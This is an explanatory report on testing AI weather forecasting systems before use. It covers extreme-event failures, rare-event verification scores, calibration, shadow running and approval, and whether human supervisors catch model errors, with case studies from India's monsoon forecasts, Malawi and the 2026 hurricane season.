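Ordinary accuracy scores can miss physical faults in AI forecasts. In *ExtremePhysBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked AI forecasts of 820 extreme events for physical relationships such as the flow of moisture into a rainstorm. Two forecasts of the tropical cyclone Meari differed by no more than 10% on each of 15 standard error measures, but their scores for physical structure differed by 9.5 points out of 100.

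Regulators could make AI forecasts worse by requiring them to obey the laws of physics. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow quickly and eventually change the weather everywhere, which is called the "butterfly effect". In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that AI weather models lack this effect. They could also train models to run the weather backwards with some skill for 6.5 days, which should be practically impossible.

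The proposed cause is that the training data leave out small, fast processes, so the models never learn how errors in those processes spread. The version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps remained useful for 9.3 days. The version that uses one-hour steps behaved more like the real atmosphere but remained useful for only 2 days.

### Places with few stations or radars

Missing measurements make forecasts less accurate and their errors harder to measure. McGovern and colleagues encountered this problem when they assembled a public set of extreme events for testing models. The United States was the only country with public, quality-controlled radar data covering nearly all its territory. Some heatwaves and freezes had too few weather stations nearby, so testers have to use ERA5 for those events. ERA5 is a dataset of past weather produced partly by a physics-based model. Most AI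 weather models were trained on it, so a model could repeat ERA5's errors and still score well.

ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis often differ on whether a heat record was broken. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 of them matched. Many of the unmatched records were close to each other in place and time, but a regulator counting the heat records a model had missed would still get a different total from each dataset.

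Their results also vary by region. WeatherNext 2's advantage over the physics-based ensemble on record heat was largest in Asia, at 31–32%, and both AI models gained least in Africa and the southern middle and high latitudes. In those southern latitudes, WeatherGen's advantage on records was only 1–2%. The study does not establish whether sparse stations explain these differences, and one year's heatwaves can strongly affect a regional average. In slides presented in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues also reported that AI forecasts make larger errors in cyclone strength than physics-based ones, particularly in the Eastern Hemisphere.

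The gap in forecast accuracy between rich and poor countries predates AI and is better documented than any gap AI has created. AI makes it possible to produce detailed forecasts for places where hardly anyone can check them.

### Invented towns and interrupted translations

AI Incident Database's *General public of Idaho* reports that on 3 January 2026 a National Weather Service office posted a wind forecast map for Camas Prairie, Idaho, with made-up place names. Mellen's *‘Whata Bod’* (2026) reports that the map gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed "Whata Bod", just to the south, escaping the worst of the wind. The agency confirmed that generative AI caused the error.

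beSpacific's *‘Whata Bod’*, which reproduces part of the article, quotes a spokeswoman as saying that a local office had used AI to make the base map. An image generator can draw letters that look like a town's name without consulting any list of towns. The office deleted the post two days later, on the day the *Washington Post* asked about it. At the time, the agency neither commonly used AI for public material nor prohibited it.

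Someone with no knowledge of meteorology could have caught this mistake by reading the map before it was posted. The direct danger was small, but residents could not find their own town on the map, and an agency that publishes maps showing places that don't exist may find it harder to persuade people to evacuate.

Translating weather warnings matters for safety because about 26 million people in the United States have limited English, according to Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026). Phone alerts come in English and Spanish, but TV and radio alerts are usually only in English. After a National Weather Service office issues a warning in English, language models translate it automatically in near real time. Professional translators and bilingual forecasters helped to train the models. GAO (2026), the US Congress's watchdog,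 found that the service offered AI translations in five languages but not nationwide, and had no plan setting out the project's goals and resource needs.

The best-documented failure in this project was an interruption rather than a mistranslation. The Spokesman-Review's *National Weather Service halts automated translation for alerts* reported that the agency stopped its automated translations in April 2025 because a contract with the AI company Lilt had lapsed. According to an internal memo that Grist reviewed, offices in the southern region, home to 77 million people, had also stopped radio translations and did not plan to return to their earlier method. An anonymous employee of the parent agency told Grist that people who did not understand English were "significantly less safe". The service depended on one supplier and, at least for radio in the south, had no fallback.

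A mistranslation could do less obvious harm. In American usage, a flood "watch" means flooding is possible, and a "warning" means it is happening or about to happen. If a translation used the same word for both, an English-speaking forecaster would be unlikely to notice, and a family might wait for a stronger message that never came.

### From a wrong output to harm

Under the cost-loss rule, an underprediction can lead to a missed warning. If a flood is more extreme than any the model can produce, no forecast in the ensemble will show it. The estimated chance will be zero, and even a very cautious threshold will not trigger an evacuation. The evidence that AI models miss extremes in this way comes from experiments and checks on past forecasts, none of which traced a missed extreme to a late warning or a death.

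In practice, another model or the forecaster on duty could still catch such a miss. But Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models tended to be wrong about the same events, so agreement among several of them is less reassuring than it seems. A physics-based model is a more independent check, and the researchers recommend continuing to run both kinds.

False alarms arise when the estimated probability is too high. Van Velthoven and colleagues report that WeatherNext 2, forecasting ten days ahead, overestimated the probability of winds far beyond the old record about fivefold on average. An official acting on a 10% forecast of such winds might really face a chance of about 2%. Physics-based models make this mistake too. In forecasts made two days ahead, ECMWF's ensemble predicted the most extreme heat about eight times too often. These results also come from past forecasts and do not show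 that anyone evacuated needlessly.

Aid can go to the wrong place, or not go at all, when software helps decide who gets it. Under Nigeria's plan for the Benue River, if a forecast wrongly stays below the threshold, officials may have nothing to confirm, and villages could flood without the planned early help. After a storm, a damage map that scores broken roofs as intact could move a district down the list for tents and food. Both examples are hypothetical. Such errors would be harder to notice than a false alarm, because the people who lost out might never learn that a forecast or score had affected their aid.

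## Testing a system before it is used

Good average scores can hide the failures that matter most, so testers have to look for those failures directly. A full test has nine steps. The tester states what the system is for, sets aside data the model has never seen, compares the system with the one already in use, tests extremes and regions separately, and checks that the forecasts make physical sense. The new system then runs on live data beside the existing one without anyone acting on its output, which is called shadow running. The organisation compares the results with acceptance thresholds it set beforehand, decides whether to approve the system, and tests it again after every update. WMO considers rigorous verification essential before operational use, but its expert bodies are still working out how to compare AI models with physics-based ones.

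### A stated purpose and unseen data

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent weekly AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers. A farmer who plants at the first rain can lose the crop if a dry spell follows, so a forecast of rain alone would have been little help. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the monsoon's local onset as the start of the first substantial five-day wet spell with no ten-day dry spell in the next 30 days. A model could predict tomorrow's temperature very well and still fail to predict this onset. The forecast's purpose also determines which errors matter most. For these farmers, a forecast that leads them to plant much too early can be worse than one that is a few days late.

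A model should be tested on years it was not trained on, because it may do better on weather it has already learned from. Few such years exist, because the training data usually run to about 2018 or later and the monsoon arrives only once a year. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) tested six AI models and one physics-based model on the years 2019 to 2024 in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*. For the AI models with public code, they added 1965 to 1978, since India's rain-gauge records go back to 1901. Forecasts for 1965 to 1978 may start from less accurate data, because those years predate weather satellites.

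Even so, ECMWF's AIFS, one of the two models chosen for the farmers' forecasts, had trained on data up to 2022, so only two of the six recent years were new to it. Aitken and colleagues list this overlap as a possible bias, though the earlier comparison found no evidence that the AI models did significantly better on their training years. They also warn of a "winner's curse", in which luck explains part of the score of a model picked as the best of several, so the model may do less well next time. The forecasts for the 2025 season avoided both problems because the team publicly archived them as it produced them.

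### Scores for rare events

Suppose a river floods on 10 days out of 1,000. A system that never warns anyone is right on 990 days, so it is 99% accurate. A second system catches 8 of the 10 floods and gives 12 false alarms.

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 hits | 12 false alarms |
| No warning | 2 misses | 978 quiet days |

The second system is right on 986 days, which makes it 98.6% accurate, slightly worse than the system that does nothing. Accuracy is a poor measure here because the quiet days swamp everything else. Three other scores are more useful:

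- The hit rate is the share of floods that had a warning: 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8.
- The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no flood followed: 12 / (8 + 12) = 0.6.
- The critical success index is the number of hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms: 8 / (8 + 2 + 12) = 0.36.

The index leaves out quiet days without a warning, so the system that never warns scores 0. The hit rate alone is easy to inflate. A system that warned every day would have a perfect hit rate of 1 but an index of 0.01.

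A false alarm ratio of 0.6 can be acceptable, depending on what the errors cost. In the earlier evacuation example, evacuating cost 2 million dollars and avoided a loss of 20 million. At those prices, ten floods without a warning would cost 200 million. With the second system, the 20 evacuations would cost 40 million and the two missed floods another 40 million, for a total of 80 million.

Buyers also need to check which figure a provider quotes. The false alarm *rate* divides the same 12 false alarms by the 990 days without a flood, giving 1.2%. Both figures are correct, but residents will care more that 12 of their 20 evacuations were unnecessary.

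Ten floods are also too few to establish how good the system is. If the floods are independent of each other, 8 hits in 10 give a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97% for the true hit rate. A system with a true hit rate of only 44% would still catch 8 or more floods out of 10 in about one test in 40. A rival system that caught 6 out of 10 would have an interval of about 26% to 88%, so the test would give little evidence of which system is better. With 80 hits in 100 floods, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%, but at one flood every 100 days that would take 27 years. Testers can reach 100 floods sooner by pooling results from many rivers, but one storm can flood several neighbouring rivers at once, and those floods add less information than independent ones.

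### Calibration

Forecasts that give a probability also need to be calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the forecasts imply. To check this, the tester groups past forecasts by their stated probability and counts how often the event followed. Suppose a model gave a 30% chance of flooding on 200 occasions and a flood followed on only 30 of them, or 15%. An official who ordered an evacuation whenever the chance reached 20% would have ordered 200 evacuations when the real chance was below that threshold.

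In the flood example, a forecaster who gave a 1% chance every day would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would be useless because they wouldn't show which days were riskier. Testers therefore measure both calibration and whether the higher probabilities fall on the days when floods happen.

Masiwal and colleagues found that all the ensemble models they tested were overconfident about the monsoon's onset. This kind of fault can often be fixed without changing the weather model. Aitken and colleagues fitted a statistical correction to past forecasts and outcomes, which brought the probabilities close to the observed frequencies. The correction also has to be tested on unseen data, so they left out each year from 2000 to 2024 in turn, fitted the correction to the other years and tested it on the year left out.

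### What the new system has to beat

A new system should be compared with whatever people would otherwise rely on. A weak comparison makes it look better than it is. Forecasters often compare monsoon predictions with the average onset date in past years, but a farmer who has seen no steady rain by late June knows that the monsoon is still to come. For a region at around 18° north, the record of past onset dates gives a 9% chance of onset in the week after 26 June. If the calculation takes into account that the rains have not yet started, the chance rises to 42%. A forecast could easily beat the 9% estimate and still be worse than what the farmer already believed.

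Aitken and colleagues set the threshold that a forecast should not be issued unless it improves on the farmer's updated expectation. The AI models alone failed this test at lead times beyond one week, but a blend of AIFS, Google's NeuralGCM and the updated record of past onsets passed.

The apparent benefit depended heavily on what the blend was compared with. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. At one week ahead, the blend improved this score by about 25% over the fixed historical record but only about 15% over the farmer's updated expectation. The advantage shrank with lead time but lasted out to four weeks, or three weeks in the test on 1965 to 1978.

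The 2025 season was a demanding live test because the monsoon reached mainland India eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks. The blend still did about as well as in a typical year. The fixed record did badly, and the blend's Brier score was about 20% better. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one monsoon.

Showing that the forecasts helped anyone is harder. Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's harvest can't show this, because a cautious farmer may sensibly buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a good year. They propose checking whether farmers change their decisions after receiving a forecast. That test is reasonable only if the farmers understood the forecast, so the team also tested the wording in focus groups.

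### Why the training score is a poor test

If a tester uses the same error score that the developers minimized in training, a good result mainly shows that the training worked. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) warns that training on a score can smooth the forecasts, and that some scores lead to too much predicted rain.

The Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project (WP-MIP), which WMO supports, is a clear example. Its organisers asked forecasting centres for 122 ten-day forecasts, starting three days apart through 2024 (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026, *WP-MIP*). They chose that year because many AI models had been trained on data up to 2022. Each centre can start its model from its own estimate of current conditions and again from ECMWF's, which helps to separate the effect of a better model from that of better starting data.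 By July 2026, 11 institutions had contributed 42 sets of forecasts.

After the seventh day of the forecast, the AI model from China's weather administration had the smallest typical error for temperature about 5.5 km up because it smoothed away weather patterns it couldn't predict. By day ten, its winds were too weak in features as large as 8,000 km across, while the other AI models' winds were markedly too weak in features smaller than about 2,000 km. A tester who looked only at the usual error score would have ranked the smoothest model first. Hybrid models kept much more of the fine detail, but their temperature errors were 0.1 to 0.2 degrees larger than those of the AI models guiding them.

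McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues call competitive standard scores "necessary but not sufficient". Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, ask whether it would be unfair to judge a model by a score it was not trained on. It might be unfair in a contest between developers, but for a public warning service the relevant score is the one that reflects the harm, regardless of which score the developer used in training.

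The reference data can cause a similar problem. Wahl (2026) points out in *Observation-based verification of AI weather prediction models* that AI weather models learn to reproduce forecasting centres' analyses. Thermometers and rain gauges give a more independent check where they exist. WP-MIP uses analyses from five centres, because a centre's own analysis tends to share its model's errors.

### Extremes, regions and physical sense

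The FourCastNet experiment showed why extremes need a separate test. Testers should also report results for each region separately, because Masiwal and colleagues found that no single model was best in every part of India and on every measure.

WP-MIP plans further work on extremes, tropical cyclones, physical consistency and regions that global studies often neglect, including Africa, South Asia and South America. Working meteorologists will also judge rain forecasts without knowing which model made them. But the archive covers only one year, which contains few rare events, and it holds single forecasts rather than ensembles, so it can't be used to check whether a model's probabilities are calibrated.

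Some physical faults are easy to catch, such as the negative rainfall that has appeared in some AI forecasts. *What is a realistic forecast?* (Ben Bouallègue, 2026) uses the term "falsification" for this kind of check, which tests whether a forecast could be a real state of the atmosphere. Subtler faults are harder to rule out. If a physics-based model breaks a balance that its designers built in, they know there is a mistake in the design or the code. An AI model has only learned the balance from examples, so Bröcker and colleagues caution that passing the check in past cases does not guarantee it will pass in the next storm. Some AI models lack the butterfly effect and still forecast well, so a failed check should lead to further investigation, not automatic rejection.

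### Live tests

Tests on past data can miss practical problems. NeuralGCM needed cloud data and atmospheric levels that were missing from the live American data it used in 2025, so the Indian programme's researchers had to estimate them. Shadow running exposes such gaps before anyone depends on the forecasts. It also guarantees that the model is tested on data it was not trained on, because the weather it forecasts has not happened yet.

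The AI Weather Quest, a public competition run by ECMWF, uses the same principle. Teams submit forecasts of temperature, pressure and rain three and four weeks ahead, and the organisers score them once the weather has happened. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first two seasons, from September 2025 to February 2026. Five models did better than historical averages at both lead times in the first season, and seven did in the second.

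The most successful entry, MicroDuet, used machine learning to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts and significantly outperformed the uncorrected forecasts on every variable. The best model that used no live physics-based forecast showed clear gains only for rain. ECMWF (2026) has since decided to continue the competition and add scores for individual regions, which a national weather service would need before it could use the results.

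Malawi's weather service is testing Bris, an AI forecasting model, in its own offices. The model comes from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute (MET Norway), which adapted it for Malawi in a 2025 pilot project. Bris has run at the Malawian service since February 2026, according to *Bris and Forecast-in-a-Box* by Østvand, Futsæter and colleagues. It can produce a ten-day forecast in 19 minutes on a powerful desktop computer. WMO's *Key Takeaways from the Learning Session* (2026) reports that the service is checking the AI forecasts alongside conventional ones, especially for heavy rain.

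The early results were good for normal weather. In *AI for EW4All in Malawi*, Mtilatila and Skålin describe Bris as comparable to ECMWF's physics-based and AI models, but needing improvement on extremes. Closer study revealed more faults. For heavy rain in December 2025, Bris seemed to spread the rain over too wide an area, and its winds may have been too weak. Its temperature forecasts were also worse than the team had first thought.

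Østvand and colleagues conclude that "more systematic evaluation is needed". WMO's project factsheet, *CREWS Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Warnings for All (EW4ALL) Malawi Project* (2026), nevertheless lists improved forecast accuracy among the project's outputs. A few cases can reveal a fault but can't establish a general improvement, so the developers' more cautious assessment is the better guide.

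It is also unclear whether a model trained for one climate will work in another, such as Malawi's. The last stage of Bris's original training used detailed data from northern Europe. *Forecasting the Future* (Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions for moving a model from one region to another as an open question. Answering it for Malawi requires local measurements. An international fund is spending 3.8 million US dollars there to repair four surface stations and install the country's first upper-air station in 15 years.

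Shadow running should last long enough to include the hazard the system is meant to handle. A trial in the dry season gives almost no information about flood warnings, even if it lasts for months.

### Approval and retesting

An organisation should set its acceptance thresholds before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose ones that the system has already met. A flood agency might require a hit rate of at least 0.7, a false alarm ratio no higher than 0.6 and no region where the new system does worse than the old one. The example system, with 8 hits in 10, would pass on its raw scores. It would fail if the agency required confidence that the true hit rate was above 0.7, because the interval extends down to 0.44. The agency has to decide which of these two standards to apply, and a named official should sign the decision.

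An agency can approve a model for only some of the uses its provider proposes. It could approve forecasts only up to five days ahead, or forecasts of a storm's location but not its wind speed. The Indian programme similarly sent forecasts only for selected areas, excluding places where dry spells often follow the first rains and places where the onset date varies too much within one grid cell.

Some models are unsuitable because they are too hard to test. Masiwal and colleagues left Google DeepMind's GenCast out of the farmers' programme, despite its good results, because it needed about 100 times as much computing as the other AI models and the team could not quickly test it on more years. They rejected FuXi-S2S because its code was not public and they could not run it on live data.

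An update can improve average performance but worsen it for one region or one kind of storm, so the agency needs to repeat the test after each update. Most AI models need so little computing that the agency can run the exact version that will go into service on decades of past weather, which is rarely practical with physics-based models. Finding years that the models have not trained on is harder. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues expect newer models to train on 2024, the WP-MIP test year, and have not yet settled on a replacement design. The agency will probably have to rely more on live testing.

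### A changing climate and the cost of waiting

No set of past data can fully represent the weather a system will face in 2035. Adding older years gives a larger sample and tests a model on unfamiliar weather, but 1965 to 1978 was cooler than today, so those years don't test it on unfamiliar heat. Bröcker and colleagues note that most evaluations cover only one or a few years, which makes any conclusion about rare events tentative. Repeating the FourCastNet experiment with the hottest years left out would give some idea of the risk, but the agency still has to check the forecasts after approval and keep another system available.

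Long testing can also do harm. Suppose the existing system really catches 60% of floods and the new one 80%. An agency that waited for 100 floods to be sure would miss 20 more floods than it would have with the new system. The harm is greatest where the existing service is weakest. MET Norway's *Successful completion of the AI for EW4All Pilot Project in Malawi* (2025) reports that around one-third of the world's population lacks adequate warning systems. When Cyclone Jude struck southern Malawi in March 2025, a power shortage prevented the weather service from running its usual regional model.

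A sensible compromise is to approve a system in stages, starting with the uses where its mistakes do least harm. Once it has passed the tests on past data, forecasters could use it as a reason to look more closely at a possible flood or to issue an extra warning. They would not use it to cancel a warning that the existing system supports until it had also passed the live test. This would cause some more false alarms and would not strictly be shadow running, but people would get some of the benefit years earlier.

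### Who should do the testing

The provider has to test first, since only the provider knows exactly which data the model has seen. It also has the strongest motive to make the results look good. Bröcker and colleagues point out that anyone who supplies forecasts has an incentive to overrate them, and that objective scores don't prevent this. Even if every published number is true, a provider can choose the variables, years and measures on which its system does best.

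The deployer knows what the forecasts are for and how much harm a missed flood would cause, so it should set the thresholds and run the live test. Large weather services can do this. NOAA, for example, checks its global AI model with its own verification system (Shi, 2026). But NOAA adapted that model from Google DeepMind's GraphCast, so it is partly evaluating its own work. A small service may be independent but lack the staff or measurements to do the same.

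Outsiders can help with both problems. MeteoIQ, a company in Berlin, compares forecasts from several providers with station measurements, as Schulze et al. explain. Bröcker and colleagues suggest independent reports like those that consumer organisations publish, perhaps with professional societies checking the models. Complete independence is rare in such a specialised field. ECMWF, for example, runs the AI Weather Quest, enters its own models and produces the data used for scoring. To compensate, it publishes every forecast and a summary of each team's method, so that others can recalculate the scores.

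An outside check is worth the extra time for a system that informs evacuations or releases aid, whether or not the law requires one. The outside tester would need the model itself or a way to run it, a list of the years its training data covers, and the right to publish a bad result.

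## Whether human supervisors catch the machine's errors

Even a system that passes every test will make some mistakes in use, and most plans for human control rely on a person on duty to catch them. That person may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a forecaster who has seen a river model be right on 200 quiet nights may approve the next forecast without looking at the gauges. The person may also distrust the machine too much and replace a good forecast with a worse one. Reducing automation bias can make this second problem worse, because more suspicious staff will probably change more correct forecasts as well as more wrong ones.

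### What a supervisor needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for human oversight of AI, developed at a 2025 meeting of researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. Under this framework, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a supervisor who watches the screen but never prevents anything doesn't count as effective. Monitoring fails if the supervisor lacks the right information, doesn't notice it or misreads it. To intervene, the supervisor needs the skill, permission and willingness to act, and there has to be an action that would help.

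A forecaster on a night shift therefore needs time to check the system's output. Someone with two minutes for each of 40 rivers can only glance at it, and Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting it quickly. Long hours watching a system that rarely fails also make for poor supervision, because people are bad at staying alert when they have nothing to do.

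The forecaster also needs information that doesn't come from the model. Someone who saw only the FourCastNet experiment's mistaken forecasts of Hurricane Lee could not have caught the error, but satellite images or a physics-based forecast might have revealed it.

Understanding a model mostly means knowing what it is good and bad at. In the 2025 hurricane season, ECMWF's AI model predicted storm tracks about as well as Google DeepMind's, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than a simple estimate from past storms, according to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the strength errors to a third of their previous size in tests on the 2025 season. So far it applies only to the single forecast, not to the ensemble that hurricane forecasters prefer. A forecaster who knew this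 could use the ensemble's track forecasts and ignore its wind forecasts.

This knowledge is of little use without the authority to act on it. If a forecaster has to wake a manager before changing a warning, residents have less time to escape. The forecaster must also be able to override the model without expecting to suffer for it. A wrong override is visibly the forecaster's own mistake, whereas a forecaster who approves a bad output can blame the software. An agency can reduce this pressure to approve by reviewing bad approvals as closely as bad overrides.

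Nobody can spot some errors during a single shift. If a model's rain forecasts became 5% too dry over a year, each night's output would still look normal. Gaube and colleagues therefore want a second group, such as the developers, to check results in bulk over days or weeks, and a third to enforce laws and contracts. But when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the checking to the other. The same could happen when a river forecasting centre and a local warning office both review a flood forecast. The framework helps find such gaps on paper, but Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that testing whether oversight works is still hard.

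### Experiments on people and AI

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared policies that rely on people to check government algorithms with research on how people use such tools. Green concluded that "the vast majority of research" suggests people can't check them reliably. Green also argued that the policies create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm their software does. According to *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), Green proposed making institutions the main safeguard instead of individual supervisors.

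Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, similarly criticise the phrase "human in the loop". They compare it to greenwashing because it can make a product sound safe without saying what the person does. They also point out that some rights under EU data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". That gives an organisation a reason to put a person into the process, however little the person does.

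*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

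The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One team had tested the same set-up on different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate in each:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
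| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, supervision is least reliable where the model far outperforms the person, which is also where people are most tempted to hand over the work.

The newest evidence shows the same pattern for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find, read and analyse the studies, and its October 2026 results cover 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on much less data, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI's performance alone. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage of the automated work, which they call a sanity check.

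In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's reasons or confidence made no significant difference, but in the 2026 results, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Human-AI combinations also did better in 2026 when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had divided the work this way in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant. Neither 2026 pattern proves a cause, because the studies differed in many other ways.

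It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a weather service. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or online workers without a forecaster's years of practice. The 2026 analysis excludes simple predictive models, and the results in both analyses vary widely from study to study. Both also measure only performance on the task, so they do not address the moral reasons for keeping a person in charge. But they undermine the common assumption that a good model with a person checking it must be better than the model alone.

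### When a supervisor adds errors

Even a competent supervisor can increase the number of errors. Suppose a model errs in 20 of 1,000 forecasts. The supervisor corrects half of these errors, which leaves 10, but also wrongly overrides 3% of the 980 good forecasts, which adds about 29. The total rises from 20 to about 39.

To break even, the supervisor can spoil at most 10 good forecasts, the same number as the errors corrected. That is about 1% of the 980 good forecasts. In general, if the model's error rate is e and the supervisor corrects a share c of the errors, the break-even override rate is c × e / (1 − e). Breaking even gets harder as the model gets more accurate. The table assumes that the supervisor always corrects half the errors.

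| Model's errors in 1,000 forecasts | Errors corrected | Break-even rate of wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.25% |

An agency can check this fairly easily by logging overrides. If all errors are equally bad, a supervisor helps only when more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, about three in four were wrong. Wilson and colleagues propose surveying people who use AI at work about how often they override it or go along with it.

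However, a missed flood can cost much more than a needless evacuation. In the earlier example, evacuating a town cost 2 million dollars and avoided a loss of 20 million. Suppose that all 20 of the model's errors are missed floods and that the other 980 forecasts correctly predict no flood. Without a supervisor, the missed floods cost 400 million dollars. With a supervisor, ten missed floods cost 200 million, ten justified evacuations cost 20 million and 29 needless ones cost about 59 million, for a total of about 279 million. The supervisor therefore saves about 121 million dollars despite nearly doubling the number of errors.

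Each flood that the supervisor catches saves 18 million, enough to pay for nine needless evacuations. The break-even override rate therefore rises from about 1% to about 9%. The real break-even rate is probably lower, because people who have evacuated for nothing several times may ignore the next order.

The same supervisor would do far more harm than good by cancelling warnings. Suppose the model issues 1,000 flood warnings, of which 20 are false. Cancelling half of the false ones saves 20 million dollars. Cancelling 3% of the 980 real ones costs about 530 million, because about 29 towns flood without an evacuation. To break even, the supervisor could cancel no more than about one in 900 real warnings. So a flood agency has good reason to let forecasters add warnings freely but withdraw them only when the model agrees.

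### Official hurricane forecasts against DeepMind's model

Hurricane forecasting allows a comparison outside the laboratory, because meteorologists can score the official forecast and the models on the same storms. Forecasters who use AI produce the official US forecast. The National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, and in 2026 it added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models, Dan Brown told the news agency AFP in an article republished by eNCA. The comparison is therefore between DeepMind's model alone and specialists who can see its output along with their other information.

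In 2026, DeepMind's model alone beat the National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days, across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. Michael Lowry, WPLG Local 10's hurricane specialist, reported the figures, which were compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. It was the second season in a row in which the model was ahead at most lead times. The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes* quotes the center acknowledging that the model beat the official forecast for the eastern Pacific in 2025 from two to five days ahead.

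DeepMind's model only matched the official forecast on storm strength. HCCA, a program that combines the strongest models and corrects their biases as it goes, performed best. It automates a version of choosing and blending models, which Brown described as a job for specialists' experience and judgment.

Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reported on 16 October that DeepMind's model was still more accurate than the official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. A week earlier, Hurricane Isaias had struck Destin, Florida. DeepMind's model had predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, and its predicted location was the closest. The American and European physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. A forecaster who gave them much weight because of their long record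 would have made the track forecast worse.

All of these figures for 2026 are preliminary. The Atlantic produced ten named storms but only one hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so the season provides little evidence of how the model handles strong Atlantic hurricanes. The eastern Pacific provides a better sample, with 20 named storms and ten hurricanes according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026), though post-season analysis may also change those totals.

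The hurricane center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth every 6 or 12 hours, and a county can't order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again each time. Forecasters wait to see whether a change lasts and then move the official track gradually. Lowry gives the example of Hurricane Lowell. Its expected track shifted well to the east in the 72 hours before it passed Hawaii in September, suddenly putting the westernmost islands at risk of a direct hit. DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its early forecasts jumped around while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner and with more consistent timing than the model did.

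That is one expert's reading of one storm. A program could also steady a forecast, for instance by averaging the model's last three runs. Forecasters would need to be better than such a program at telling a real change from a passing jump, and the comparison with DeepMind's raw output does not test whether they are. Adjusting gradually also leaves people on the new track with less time to prepare when the jump turns out to be real.

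### Forecasting a storm and issuing a warning

Ramsdale (2026) argues in *Beyond the forecast* that human expertise still matters in the age of AI. Britain's Met Office says that operational meteorologists will remain integral to forecasts and warnings, "using their expert knowledge where it counts". Its Expert Weather Hub, a team of senior meteorologists, advises on changes to model output and on how to refine forecasts. The Met Office says other staff work alongside air traffic controllers, the armed forces and the agency that runs England's main roads. Kirstine Dale, its chief AI officer, told Tech Monitor that people are still needed to interpret unprecedented events and validate results.

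Dale's point about unprecedented events fits the evidence that AI models can fail on storms unlike their training data. But forecasters have no experience of unprecedented storms either. They can reason from physics and check live measurements, so they may notice that a forecast is wrong, but they may not be able to produce a better one. The Met Office employs these forecasters, so it has reason to defend their role. Scoring its raw and edited forecasts separately would show how much accuracy the editing adds.

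Much of the work Ramsdale's colleagues do requires judgments beyond prediction. A track forecast shows where the storm will probably go, but someone has to decide how likely a direct hit must be before an island gets a warning, and how to word the warning so that people act. Hawaii spent a record 228 hours under tropical cyclone watches or warnings in 2026, according to WeatherNation. A more accurate track might have shortened that time, but people would still have had to decide how much disruption was worth accepting for a given chance of a hurricane.

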